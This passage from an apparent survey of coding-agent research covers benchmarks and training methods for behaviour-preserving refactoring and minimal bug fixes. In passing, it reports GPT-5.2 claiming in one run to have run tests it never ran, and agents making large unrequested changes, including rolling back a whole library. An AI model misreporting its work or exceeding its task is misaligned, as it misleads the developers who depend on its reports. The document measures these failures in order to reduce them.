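The models differed more clearly on the required checklist items. Weaker models met all of them in fewer than 35% of tasks, and stronger ones in up to 55%. Agents often copied code into a new shared file and left the old version in place, or connected the new file to only some of the code that should use it. They also sometimes lost features, for example by merging two similar implementations and dropping something that only one of them did. Agents rarely broke the rules against harmful changes, but when they did, one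 of the most common faults was deleting functionality they should have moved.

### Detailed and vague requests

*CODETASTE* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the wording of the request matters. Its 100 tasks are larger still, averaging 91.5 files and about 2,600 changed lines in the human developers' patches. Each task has a detailed version of about 1,900 characters, which describes the restructuring the developers carried out, and a vague version averaging 38 characters, which names only an area to improve.

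The score has two parts. The first is whether the patch preserves the code's behavior, which the benchmark measures by running the project's tests. To allow for tests that fail at random, the researchers ran the tests five times on the original code and five times on the developers' version. A patch passes if it has at least as many passing tests, and no more failing tests, than the worst of those runs. The second is how much of the intended change the agent made. The benchmark checks this with about 81 rules per task, each describing an old code pattern that should disappear or a new one that should appear.

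The alignment score multiplies the two parts:

alignment = (1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0) × (share of rules satisfied)

Suppose a task has 80 rules and the agent satisfies 72 of them. Its alignment is 0.9 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. An agent that changes nothing passes the tests but satisfies no rules, so it also scores 0.

The table shows average results for two of the five models that Thillen and colleagues tested.

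| Model and request | Rules satisfied | Patches passing the tests | Alignment | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, detailed | 89.0% | 76% | 69.6% | 1,978 |
| GPT-5.2, vague | 10.6% | 87% | 7.9% | 632 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, detailed | 67.0% | 43% | 32.1% | 1,522 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, vague | 12.0% | 66% | 6.2% | 929 |

With vague requests, no model scored above 7.9%. The agents made smaller changes, and usually not the ones the human developers had made. Broken code does not explain the low scores, because the agents were more likely to pass the tests when requests were vague.

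In one task, from the testing library Mockito, the developers had split one large package into five and renamed several central classes. Given the vague request "Improve internal organization and naming", both models mainly corrected spelling mistakes in class names. Both satisfied at least 99% of the rules when they had the detailed description.

A good refactor can get a low alignment score on a vague request, because there may be several good ways to reorganise a codebase and the rules give credit for only one. Agents could do well when the request had an obvious answer. When asked to "Modernize type declarations across the codebase" in a Go project, GPT-5.2 replaced an outdated expression in 231 files and satisfied every rule. Having GPT-5.2 write a plan first raised its average score on vague requests from 7.9% to 15.1%.

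On the detailed requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied two thirds of the rules but passed the tests in only 43% of tasks, so an agent can carry out much of a requested restructuring and still damage the code. Thillen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to run search-and-replace commands over many files at once, while GPT-5.2 made individual edits. In the Mockito task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran such commands on every Java file in the test folder, and the project no longer built. More testing does not seem to explain the gap between the two models, because GPT-5.2 ran the tests less often. In one run, GPT-5.2 also reported running tests it had never run.

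The alignment score is less useful for detecting unrequested edits. A rule about a new pattern is satisfied once the pattern appears anywhere, and extra changes don't lower the score if the tests still pass. In a task from the database tool Bytebase, the developers changed 51 files. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both satisfied 100% of the rules, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 43 files and GPT-5.2 changed 87, some of them outside the scope of the original refactor.

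Thillen and colleagues therefore also measured precision, the share of changed lines that match a rule. With detailed requests, precision was about 50% for most agents and 48.5% for the human developers. This suggests agents with a clear specification don't make many more unrelated edits than people. But because about half the lines in a correct human patch match no rule, the measure is too coarse to detect a small unrelated edit, such as one added retry in the billing code.

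### Behaviour changes that tests miss

All these benchmarks use tests to check whether the refactored code behaves as before. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) measured how much such tests miss. Differential fuzzing runs two versions of a program on many automatically generated inputs and compares the outputs.

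In one experiment, six models each rewrote 364 small Python programs from three standard collections twice, once to make them faster and once to simplify them, producing 4,368 refactorings. The prompt included an instruction to return the program unchanged if the model could not rewrite it safely.

The inputs had to be valid for each program, because a function that expects a sorted list may reasonably fail on an unsorted one. GPT-4 had drafted the rules for valid inputs in an earlier project, and people had checked them. A fuzzer, a program that generates test inputs, then produced 2,000 inputs for each single function or 1,000 for each complete program. Dristi and Dwyer ran the old and new versions on every input and counted the refactoring as a change in behaviour if any output differed.

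This method could catch the damaged CSV export from the billing example, where 12.50 became 12.5. A test that uses the amount 12.75 would still pass, but among 2,000 generated amounts, some would almost certainly end in zero and reveal the difference.

After removing versions that timed out or did not compile, the researchers had 3,538 refactorings. Of these, 933 (26.4%) behaved differently from the original on at least one input. The rate ranged from 18.6% for GPT-4o to 35.1% for Codestral. It was 32.1% in the collection of complete programs, and 22.1% and 25.3% in the two collections of single functions. Simplifying code changed its behavior about as often as speeding it up did, although simplifying usually requires less restructuring.

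The collections' own tests missed 202 of the 933 behaviour changes, or about 22%. Across all the refactorings, roughly one in 18 changed the program's behaviour and still passed every test. The complete programs had about 21 tests each, seven times as many as the functions in the least-tested collection, but the share of missed changes was almost the same. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many of the extra tests may repeat the same paths through the code.

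The 26.4% rate is a poor estimate of how often current agents change behaviour. The models tested are older, and each had one attempt with no chance to run the code and correct a mistake. On the other hand, the programs were tiny compared with a real codebase, and the rate was highest for the most complex ones. The finding about missed changes may apply better to current agents, because it depends largely on the tests. A stronger test suite would miss fewer changes, and the billing module's suite might miss more because it has no test for the export.

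In October 2026 the same researchers released a tool that automates much of the fuzzing method, including writing the program that generates the inputs. However, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) point out in *DIFUZZI* that matching outputs on every generated input do not prove that two programs are equivalent. The tool also compares only returned values and printed output. It doesn't yet check changes to files or shared data, so it would miss the error if the refactored billing code stopped writing refunds to an audit log file.

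### Why size matters

An error rate that seems very low for a single behaviour can become a serious problem in a large refactor. Suppose the billing module has 40 separate behaviours that customers or other programs rely on, and each has a 0.99 probability of surviving. If the losses are independent, the probability that all 40 survive is 0.99 multiplied by itself 40 times:

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67

About one refactor in three would lose something. With 200 behaviours the result is much worse:

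0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

To have a 90% chance of keeping all 200, the agent would need to keep each one with a probability of about 0.9995, losing roughly one in every 1,900.

Independence means that losing one behaviour doesn't change the chance that the agent loses another. Real refactors often violate this assumption. A careless search-and-replace command can break 50 behaviours at once, and a misunderstanding about what counts as an error message can affect every message in the module. When losses cluster like this, more refactors preserve everything than the formula predicts, but those that fail lose more behaviours. In the most extreme case, a single mistake with a probability of 0.01 breaks all 200 behaviours, so all of them survive 99% of the time.

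If an agent has a 0.01 chance of losing each of 200 behaviours, it loses two per refactor on average, whether or not the losses are independent. The average is the same whether it loses a couple every time or all 200 in one refactor out of a hundred.

The probability of being preserved also varies between behaviours. An agent that runs the tests can find and repair what it breaks in tested code, so the losses are likely to concentrate in code without tests. The probability may also fall as the task grows, if the agent has more files to keep track of. Results from Xu and colleagues hint at this. An agent that completes one step 82.6% of the time should complete two independent steps about 68% of the time, but the success rate for combined refactorings was 39.4%. This suggests that coordinating the steps adds difficulty, although 33 combined tasks is a small sample.

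### The effect of a preservation instruction

None of these studies reports running the same large refactor with and without an instruction to preserve existing code. They show how often agents preserve behaviour under particular prompts, but not how much the instruction changes that rate.

Lin and colleagues told agents explicitly not to change behaviour, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests in more than 90% of tasks. The same model passed in 43% of tasks when given the detailed requests from Thillen and colleagues, whose general prompt told agents to complete the task in its entirety but didn't mention existing behaviour. This difference doesn't show that the preservation instruction helped, because the studies also used different harnesses, tests and tasks. The typical refactor in Lin and colleagues' benchmark involves only a few files, while the average in the other is more than 90.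 To isolate the effect of the instruction, researchers would have to change only that part of the prompt and keep the model, harness and task the same.

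## Experiments where the smallest correct fix is known

Researchers can most easily measure the effect of a preservation instruction on a bug they planted. The smallest fix is to undo the bug, so they know exactly how much editing the task needs.

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, compared requests with and without such an instruction on 400 short Python functions. They took correct functions from an existing benchmark and planted one or two small bugs in each, for example by changing `<` to `<=`, changing a plus to a minus, or making a loop run one step too far. They kept a function only if the planted bugs made it fail its tests. The functions average about 10 lines, and half of the fixes change a single symbol or word.

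Each model received a buggy function and a description of what it should do, and returned a corrected function in one reply. The models had no tools and could not run the tests, so the results may not hold for a coding agent that runs the same model in a loop.

### Measuring excess edits

Zhu and colleagues count edits in tokens, which are units of Python code such as keywords, names, operators and brackets. The distance between two versions of a function is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other, divided by the token count of the longer version. Comments and formatting don't count.

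Excess edit distance compares the model's edit with the known fix:

excess = distance(model's version, buggy code) − distance(known fix, buggy code)

Suppose a function has 100 tokens and the known fix replaces one of them, giving the fix a distance of 1/100, or 0.01. If a model replaces 21 tokens instead, its distance is 0.21 and its excess is 0.20. An excess of 0.5 is a very large rewrite, since even a model that makes the correct change and also adds 100 new tokens has a distance of 101/200 and an excess just under 0.5.

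The researchers calculated the excess only for versions that passed the tests, because a model that returned the buggy code unchanged would otherwise score well on this measure.

Zhu and colleagues gave 20 models, five times each, a function with a boundary that was off by one. Changing a single line was enough to pass all five of the function's tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 that checked the inputs, converted number types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. Its version also passed all five tests. Among the models whose answers all passed, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60.

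The models also differed widely across the whole benchmark. When asked only to fix the function, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 passed at least 90% of the tasks with an average excess of 0.06 to 0.08, while GPT-5.5 passed about 82% with an excess of 0.30. The Claude models fixed more functions while rewriting less code, so a higher pass rate doesn't require more rewriting.

Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing fixes, without knowing which model wrote them, to check whether the measure matches what developers care about. Most of them considered the fix with the lower excess more faithful to the original in 96.9% of the decided cases, and easier to review in 94.8%.

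However, a high excess doesn't prove that an edit was unnecessary. In a separate audit of 100 high-excess fixes, a reviewer found needless edits in 79 and valid alternative fixes in 17, and could not decide on the other four.

### What the extra edits were

Zhu and colleagues also had five models repair a larger set of 2,000 buggy functions. GPT-5.5 labelled the 530 repairs that passed and had an excess of at least 0.5. A repair can have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

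| Kind of extra edit | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive checks and fallbacks | 64.2% | Added parsing and input checks where one condition was wrong |
| Rewritten data flow | 63.2% | Replaced a simple count with new loops and dictionaries |
| Changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% | Wrote one JSON array instead of one record per line |
| New features | 23.6% | Added a legend, a grid and extra curves to a plot |
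| Backup data or resources | 3.2% | Added a hardcoded word list in case the usual one was missing |

The changed outputs matter most for preservation. In the JSON example, GPT-5.5 fixed the planted bugs and passed the tests, but its change to the output would break any program that reads the file line by line. The finance department's spreadsheet in the billing example could break in the same way.

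Some smaller rewrites also changed the program's output or side effects. GPT-5.5 labelled all 8,195 passing repairs and marked such a change in 1.6% of those no larger than the known fix, and in 17.9% of those with an excess between 0 and 0.1. Across all groups, the rate was roughly one in five, but this figure is approximate because five models that labelled the same sample agreed only moderately on this category.

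Zhu and colleagues suggest that the models misjudge the kind of task they have. Excess edits were largest for bugs in list positions, slices and conditions, where a model can treat one wrong symbol as a sign that the whole function needs more safety checks. The model then produces the robust version it might write from scratch. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the edits and did not test it separately.

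The wording of the request may also have contributed. The plain request ends with "Fix and complete my function," and a model could reasonably take "complete" to mean that something is missing. Nobody had told the models to keep their edits small in this condition, so their over-editing did not break any instruction.

### Adding one clause to the request

The second condition added a clause to the end of the same request, "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Zhu and colleagues compared the two requests in 50 settings, testing most of the models twice, once with extended reasoning and once with little or none.

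The average excess fell by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131, and it fell in all 50 settings. Added complexity, which measures new branches and nesting, fell by 26.6%. The pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.1), from 81.5% to 83.7%, and it improved in 40 of the 50 settings.

The instruction reduces excess rewriting without reducing correctness. Models that rewrote the most usually improved the most. The excess for GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort fell from 0.299 to 0.159, while the excess for Claude Opus 4.7, which was already low, fell only slightly.

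But two thirds of the excess remained. In a 100-token function, 0.131 is equivalent to replacing about 13 more tokens than necessary. Forgetting can't explain this, because the instruction came right after the code in a short prompt. A competing instruction is also an unlikely cause, since the general instructions were only to fix the code and leave the function's signature and description alone. The clause is vague, though, because "as much as possible" doesn't specify which changes the fix requires. A model that treats an input check as part of a proper fix can therefore add one without detecting a conflict.

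More specific wording reduced the excess further. Zhu and colleagues tried three alternatives on one model, Qwen3-14B:

| Request | Pass rate | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Find the bug first, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Stay within a three-line edit budget | 79.3% | 0.024 |

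The three-line budget cut the excess by about 80%, and the model still passed slightly more tasks than with the plain request. A budget leaves less room for interpretation than a general instruction, but setting one was possible here only because the fixes were known to be tiny. A developer who requests a module split can't say in advance how many lines it should take.

### Reasoning and model size

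More reasoning before answering did not reliably make the edits smaller. With the plain request, reasoning slightly reduced the excess for most of the models that Zhu and colleagues could compare with and without it, but GPT-5.5 added considerably more complexity when it reasoned. With the preservation clause, reasoning made Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more faithful and DeepSeek V3.2 less faithful.

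Larger models didn't consistently over-edit less. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, which ranges from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models generally fixed more bugs. But with the plain request, excess editing rose from 0.108 in the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.127 in the 32-billion-parameter one. This increase and the large gaps between companies' models suggest that over-editing depends more on how a model was trained than on how capable it is.

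### A second benchmark that counts necessary edits

Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions with a different measure in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*. They had language models write the bugs, since such bugs can resemble a programmer's mistakes more closely than swapped operators do. The main set has 5,751 programs with one to four single-line bugs each.

Besides the usual pass rate, the benchmark measures precision, the share of a model's changed lines that the fix needed, and recall, the share of bugs that the model fixed. To judge each bug separately, the researchers put the model's edit for that bug into a copy of the program, apply the known fixes for all the other bugs and run the tests. Suppose a program has two one-line bugs, and a model fixes both but changes ten lines. Its recall is 100% and its precision is 20%. The scoring allows a few extra lines if the model's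 particular fix depends on them.

All the models had instructions to make minimal edits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests almost equally often, at 75.7% and 76.1%, but their precision was 71.8% and 39.7%, respectively.

These figures are lower than they would be on typical bugs, because Chai and colleagues removed 1,838 programs that nearly every model had repaired perfectly. With those included, GPT-5.1-Codex's precision was 50.3%, still the lowest of the nine models.

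On a sample of 500 programs, removing the instruction to make minimal edits lowered GPT-5.1-Codex's precision to below 20% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 40 percentage points. This supports the finding that an instruction to preserve existing code helps a great deal but doesn't fully stop models from changing more than necessary.

The two studies report different results on simple bugs. In an early pilot, Chai and colleagues found that frontier models reached at least 90% precision on bugs made by swapping operators, and Zhu and colleagues made their bugs in a similar way. The choice of models could explain much of the difference, since some models in the later study also made very small edits. The benchmarks also measure edits differently: if a model replaces five tokens on the line that contains the bug, one benchmark counts one edited line and the other counts five edits.

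Chai and colleagues also tested a setup closer to the way coding agents work, giving models up to three attempts along with the tests and error messages. The models fixed more bugs, but in most cases their precision stayed the same or fell. Even Claude Code reached only about 50% precision. Test feedback shows whether the program works, but not whether the last attempt changed more lines than necessary.

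Some extra edits also broke working code. In a hand-checked sample of failed patches, 39.2% fixed every planted bug but failed because another change introduced an error.

### Rewards that ignore edit size

One explanation for over-editing is the way companies train models to code. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, describe a standard recipe for software engineering agents in which the score depends only on the tests:

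reward = 1 if every test passes, otherwise 0

This formula ignores edit size, so a one-line fix and a 60-line rewrite both earn 1 if they pass. If rewrites pass even slightly more often than small fixes, say 75% of the time instead of 70%, training will favour rewriting. The tests usually cover some existing features and the new fix, so a patch that breaks a tested feature earns nothing. But an agent that splits the billing module would lose no reward for adding automatic payment retries, or for damaging a CSV export that no test covers.

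In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation directly by training small models to repair code in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. One version of the training based the reward on correctness alone. The other, called PRepair, also reduced the reward for correct repairs that changed more lines than the model's other correct attempts at the same bug. This penalty applied only once the model could reliably fix that bug, so that it would not learn to avoid necessary edits.

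The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A fix counts as small if it passes the tests and changes no more lines than the reference fix.

| Training | Python, passing | Python, passing and small | Verilog, passing | Verilog, passing and small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Correctness and edit size | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

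Training on correctness alone made the model better at repairing Verilog but far worse at keeping its edits small. Adding the edit penalty reversed that decline and kept the improvement in correctness. Because Ke and colleagues kept the data and the amount of training the same, this is good evidence that a tests-only reward can cause over-editing.

Test-based rewards may also cause over-editing in commercial coding agents, but this remains a hypothesis. Companies rarely publish their full reward formulas, and at least one does not rely on tests alone. Cursor says that part of the reward for its Composer model comes from the edits the model makes. As a side effect, Composer at one point learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Other parts of training could also encourage over-editing. For instance, if human graders prefer answers that look thorough, a model could learn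 to add checks even without test-based rewards.

### Training models to make smaller edits

Zhu and colleagues also tried to train the habit away, using a small model called Qwen3-4B. Their reward for a passing repair falls as its excess rises:

reward = 0.1 − excess if the tests pass, otherwise −0.2

A passing repair the same size as the known fix earns 0.1. One with an excess of 0.20 earns −0.1, and one with an excess of 0.30 earns −0.2, the same as a failed repair. If the excess is larger still, a passing repair earns less than a failed one. The rule is harsh, since most developers would surely prefer a bulky fix to a broken program, but it gives the model a strong reason to keep its edits small.

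The team compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, here the known minimal fixes. The fine-tuned model passed 93.2% of tasks with almost no excess editing on the kinds of bugs it had seen in training, but its pass rate fell to 45.8% on 20 new kinds. It seems to have learned to reverse a particular list of changes rather than to edit carefully. Its score on a general programming benchmark also dropped, from 32.6% to 17.7%.

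Reinforcement learning generalised much better. The pass rate was 80.2% on familiar kinds of bug and 78.2% on new ones, with an excess of about 0.05 on both, and the general programming score stayed roughly the same. Two other training methods, which used the model's own smallest passing repairs as examples or as preferred answers, matched this pass rate on new kinds of bug but had about twice the excess. When the researchers removed the edit penalty from reinforcement learning and rewarded only correctness, the excess on new kinds of bug was 0.189.

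In *PAFT*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) show that supervised fine-tuning can avoid this failure. They line up each faulty program with its corrected version and mark the tokens that appear in both. During training, mistakes on those tokens count double, which gives the model a stronger signal to copy the code that should stay the same. Training also starts with small fixes and moves on to larger ones.

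Yang and colleagues trained on 1,535 programming exercises and tested on real bugs from Java projects. The pass rate of one small model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, was 5.8% before training, 6.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 10.1% with PAFT. The average edit in a passing patch shrank from 143 characters before training to 94 after ordinary fine-tuning and 81 with PAFT. In a separate comparison, turning off only the double weighting lowered the pass rate to 8.3% and increased the average edit to 111 characters, so the weighting accounts for a good part of the benefit.

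The difference between the two fine-tuning results probably comes partly from the training examples. Zhu and colleagues generated their bugs from a short list of rules, which makes it easy for a model to memorise the reversals. Pairs of faulty and corrected exercises are likely to be more varied. The studies also used different models and tests, so neither shows that one training method is better in general.

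When Yang and colleagues asked the untrained model in PAFT for a minimal change, its pass rate rose to 8.3%, but its average edit stayed about the same size, at 149 characters. The averages cover slightly different sets of solved bugs, so they aren't perfectly comparable. Still, a request that works well on a frontier model may do little to shrink a small model's edits.

Some evidence suggests that training a model to make smaller edits carries over to real code. After reinforcement learning on planted Python bugs, Qwen3-4B made smaller edits when trying to fix real Java bugs, and its excess editing fell from 0.114 to 0.060. But it fixed only about 7% of those bugs both before and after training.

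### Why large refactors may be different

Zhu and colleagues exclude architectural refactoring and new features from their study because broad rewrites are intentional in those tasks. This seriously limits how far their results apply to a request like the billing one.

Edit size is a poor measure of preservation once code has to move. If an agent moves a 500-token function to another file unaltered, a token count registers 500 deletions and 500 insertions, although the program may behave exactly as before. If the agent changes one word in an error message, the count registers a single replacement, even though the agent has broken the developer's instruction to preserve existing code. There is also no single known correct patch to subtract from the agent's edit.

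An instruction to edit as little as possible could do harm on large refactors, where agents already tend to change too few files and leave old code in place. "Keep as much of the original code as possible" might lead them to stop even earlier, with a tidy patch but an empty third package. None of these experiments could detect that problem, because a ten-line function has almost nothing in it to leave unfinished. For the billing module, "move these functions without changing their contents" would be safer than a general request for a small patch.

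The habit of improving code while editing it may well carry over to large refactors, especially if an agent retypes functions as it moves them. If it retypes 200 functions and makes an unrequested change to one in 20, a reviewer would struggle to find those ten changes in a patch where nearly every line is new. An agent that moves code with a cut-and-paste command avoids this risk, though it still has to edit the code that connects the functions to the rest of the program.

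Chai and colleagues found that precision fell as programs grew longer, and that the gap between models persisted on a harder set that included files of up to 1,222 lines from real projects. GPT-5.5 passed 84.3% of those tasks with a precision of 60.9%, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 75.8% with a precision of 77.8%. But these tasks were bug fixes with a known answer. Studies that test minimality prompts on whole repositories, or measure how much of a repository patch is necessary, come closer to the conditions of a large refactor.

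## Unrequested changes in patches to whole repositories

*Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which a coding agent changed much more than its task required. In the open-source project balatro-rs, an agent had to remove three lines of dead code (code that never runs). It submitted a pull request (a proposed change for maintainers to review) that changed 16,881 lines in 89 files. The developers compared the result to a buffer overflow, a dangerous kind of security bug. In the smaller case, an agent only had to raise a time limit to fix an unreliable test, but it added so much extra code that a reviewer objected that "defensive coding is not required in test code" and demanded the smallest possible change.

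Tian and colleagues picked these two cases as illustrations. They also counted how often agents reorganise code while working on something else, and found much less reorganisation in the typical patch than in these two.

### Refactoring mixed into other work

The count covers 128 issues from Java projects. All are bug reports or requests for features and improvements, and none is mainly a request for refactoring. Twelve models had attempted every issue in each of three harnesses. The researchers identified refactorings with a tool that compares the structure of the code before and after a patch. It found at least one refactoring in 21.43% of the 3,691 usable agent patches and in 36.72% of the developers' patches. Agents averaged 0.66 refactorings per patch and developers averaged 1.75.

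The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these figures are out of date. They suggest that agents of that period tidied up surrounding code less often than people did. The averages exclude two patches in which an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro rolled a whole library back to an older version without being asked, changing 476 files in one and 111 in the other. The researchers excluded these patches because the tool wrongly counted the rollbacks as 1,122 refactorings.

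When agents mixed refactoring into their patches, the patches were less likely to compile. After adjusting for issue difficulty, patch size, model and harness, Tian and colleagues found that the odds of compiling were 0.42 times those of patches without refactoring. For example, if 60% of patches without refactoring compiled, about 39% of comparable patches with refactoring would. They found no significant link between refactoring and whether the patch resolved the issue.

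The risk was highest for refactorings that changed a method, which is a function belonging to a class. In one task, other code relied on a method with two inputs. The correct patches left that method alone and added a second one with three inputs. One agent instead added the third input to the existing method, so the two-input version no longer existed and the code did not compile.

This is only an association. A model that misunderstands an issue may reorganise more code and also make more mistakes, without one causing the other.

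### Repairing the patch afterwards

Tian and colleagues also built RefUntangle, which repairs a patch after the agent has finished. A language model receives the issue, the patch and the list of refactorings, and judges whether each refactoring is safe and whether the fix needs it. The model then rewrites the patch to keep refactorings that are needed and safe, correct those that are needed but unsafe, and remove those that are not needed, even if they are safe.

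The researchers applied this to patches that had not resolved their issue. The share that compiled rose from 18.92% to 47.03% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the repairing model, and from 19.75% to 29.62% with DeepSeek-V3.2. After repair, only 16 of 370 patches with Gemini and 6 of 476 with DeepSeek passed all the tests.

One of the successes came from Gson, a library that converts Java objects to text. The agent had written the right fix but also pasted part of an unrelated test over the top of the file. RefUntangle removed the pasted code and kept the fix, and the patch then passed.

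Nobody checked the models' judgements by hand, and the two models disagreed. DeepSeek marked 71% of the patches as containing an unnecessary or unsafe refactoring, while Gemini marked 50%. Tian and colleagues also compared the repaired patches only with the originals, so some of the improvement may have come from having a model revise a broken patch, whether or not it had a list of refactorings.

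### Testing each part of a patch

Refactoring is only one kind of unrequested change. A broader, more recent study, *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* by Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), covers 7,660 successful runs in GitHub's Copilot CLI harness by 18 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Most of the runs (6,728) are from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from Python projects. The other 932 are from DeepSWE, which has 113 longer tasks, mostly new features, in five programming languages.

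Every patch in the study passed its task's tests. That is a low bar, since maintainers would turn down many patches that pass. The researchers therefore tested each part of every patch in four steps:

1. They replay the run. Starting from the original files, they repeat the agent's edits and record which step last wrote or deleted each line. On SWE-bench Verified, 96.7% of the runs reproduced the submitted patch exactly, and the researchers dropped the others.
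2. They split the final patch into units. A unit is a continuous block of changed lines in one file, and a new file counts as one unit. Each unit is either code, a test, documentation, configuration, or a change to comments or formatting.
3. They undo one unit, leave the rest of the patch in place and run the task's tests. If a test fails, the patch needed that unit. If every test passes, the unit is unneeded. They then restore it and move on to the next one.
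4. They label the step that wrote each unit, for example as debugging, making the fix or revising the fix. Simple rules settle the clearest cases and a language model labels the others.

The main measure is necessity precision:

necessity precision = needed units ÷ all units

Goel and colleagues mostly report it only for code units. SWE-bench Verified replaces test files with its own before grading, so undoing a test the agent wrote can't change the result.

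Suppose an agent fixes a bug that gives refunds the wrong sign, both on screen and in the billing module's CSV export. Its patch has 10 code units. Undoing any one of seven makes a test fail, but the tests still pass without any one of these three:

- a renamed variable
- a new error for negative amounts
- the correction to the CSV export, which no test runs

The patch has a necessity precision of 7/10. But the developer wanted the export corrected, so the low score is partly due to the tests.

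Undoing units one at a time can also mislead. If two units guard against the same error, the tests still pass when only one is undone, so both look unneeded, even though undoing both might break the program.

### Why agents' patches are longer

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. The ratio was 1.09 outside test files and 0.86 for code alone, so most of the extra length is tests and documentation. The comparison is also a little unfair to the agents, because the benchmark stores the developers' tests separately for grading and doesn't count them in the length of the developers' patches.

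Goel and colleagues count both added tests and unneeded units as "extra edits". Tests made up 61% of these, code 21%, documentation 13%, and comments and formatting 5%.

Many developers would welcome the tests. When the researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code, the agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, while the existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%. But a developer who had told the agent to leave the test files alone would still have reason to object.

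On average, about 11% of the code units in a patch were unneeded. However, more than half of the patches have only one code unit, which is always needed because undoing it brings the original bug back. Across all patches, 3,987 of about 15,200 code units (26%) were unneeded. A large refactor has many units, so the 26% is probably the better guide. On DeepSWE, where patches have about six times as many units, an average of 20% of the code units in a patch were unneeded, and 58% of the extra edits were code.

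### What the unneeded code does

To test whether the unneeded code was harmless, like the renamed variable, the researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol write small scripts that call the changed code and print the results. They ran the scripts with and without each of 3,559 unneeded units, and 89% of the units changed the program's behaviour. A typical unit raised or suppressed an error on inputs similar to those in the issue. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote its own scripts for a sample of the units, and these detected changes for 81% of them, compared with 89% for GPT-6.1 Sol's scripts on the same sample.

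The 89% isn't a rate of unwanted changes. The researchers also ran the scripts on the developers' patches, which separates untested fixes from changes the developers didn't make.

| Result of the scripts | Share of unneeded units | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's patch behaves like the agent's full patch | 35.5% | The corrected CSV export |
| The developer's patch behaves as if the unit were missing | 44.6% | The new error for negative amounts |
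| Mixed results, or the developer's patch matches neither version | 8.5% | |
| The scripts find no difference | 11.5% | The renamed variable |

The second row is the most worrying for a developer who wants existing behaviour preserved. It contains 1,586 code units, about one in ten of all those the agents wrote. These units passed the tests but changed what the program does in ways that the developer's own solution did not.

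### Why the comparison with developers reverses

Judged only by the task's tests, agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified had slightly higher average necessity precision than developers' patches (0.887 versus 0.864). Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers did. Three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left significantly more.

Goel and colleagues then used a stricter oracle that also covers behaviour the tests miss. It counts an untested unit as needed if the unit changes behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch. Both scores rose, but the developers' rose much more, to 0.970, compared with 0.925 for the agents. The agents had led by 2.3 percentage points under the earlier oracle and now trailed by 4.5.

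The refund example shows how this can happen. Suppose the tests cover two of the three code units in the developer's own fix, and the third is the correction to the CSV export. Under the tests alone, the developer scores 2/3, or 0.67, just below the agent's 0.70. The stricter oracle also counts the export correction, which both patches contain, so the developer's score rises to 3/3 and the agent's to 8/10. The renamed variable and the new error still count against the agent.

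Part of the reversal comes from the method, because the stricter oracle treats the developer's patch as the standard. An untested unit in the developer's patch counts as needed if it changes behaviour, while one in the agent's patch has to match the developer's choice. As a result, the oracle reclassified 84% of the developers' untested units as needed but only 35% of the agents'. When Goel and colleagues counted any change in behaviour as needed for both groups, agents were ahead again by 0.8 points.

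The reversal therefore shows that agents' untested code often does something the developer did not choose, not that agents write more useless code than people. Unchosen behaviour should matter more than useless code to a developer who has asked for existing behaviour to stay the same.

The amount of unneeded code also varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved almost the same share of tasks (80.6% and 81.4%), but Claude left 0.34 unneeded code units per task and Gemini left 1.23. Running a model in a different harness changed its necessity precision by less than two points, so the difference seems to come mainly from the model. On DeepSWE, but not on SWE-bench Verified, models that solved more tasks also tended to leave more unneeded code.

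### Leftovers or part of the fix

An agent might leave unneeded code behind because it tried several ideas and never cleaned up, as *TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) argues. In one of the paper's examples, an agent fixed a memory leak in the Linux kernel after three rounds of editing and testing. The first two attempts failed, but the agent kept the edits from both. The final patch changed 21 lines, but only three were necessary, and those three were identical to the human developer's fix.

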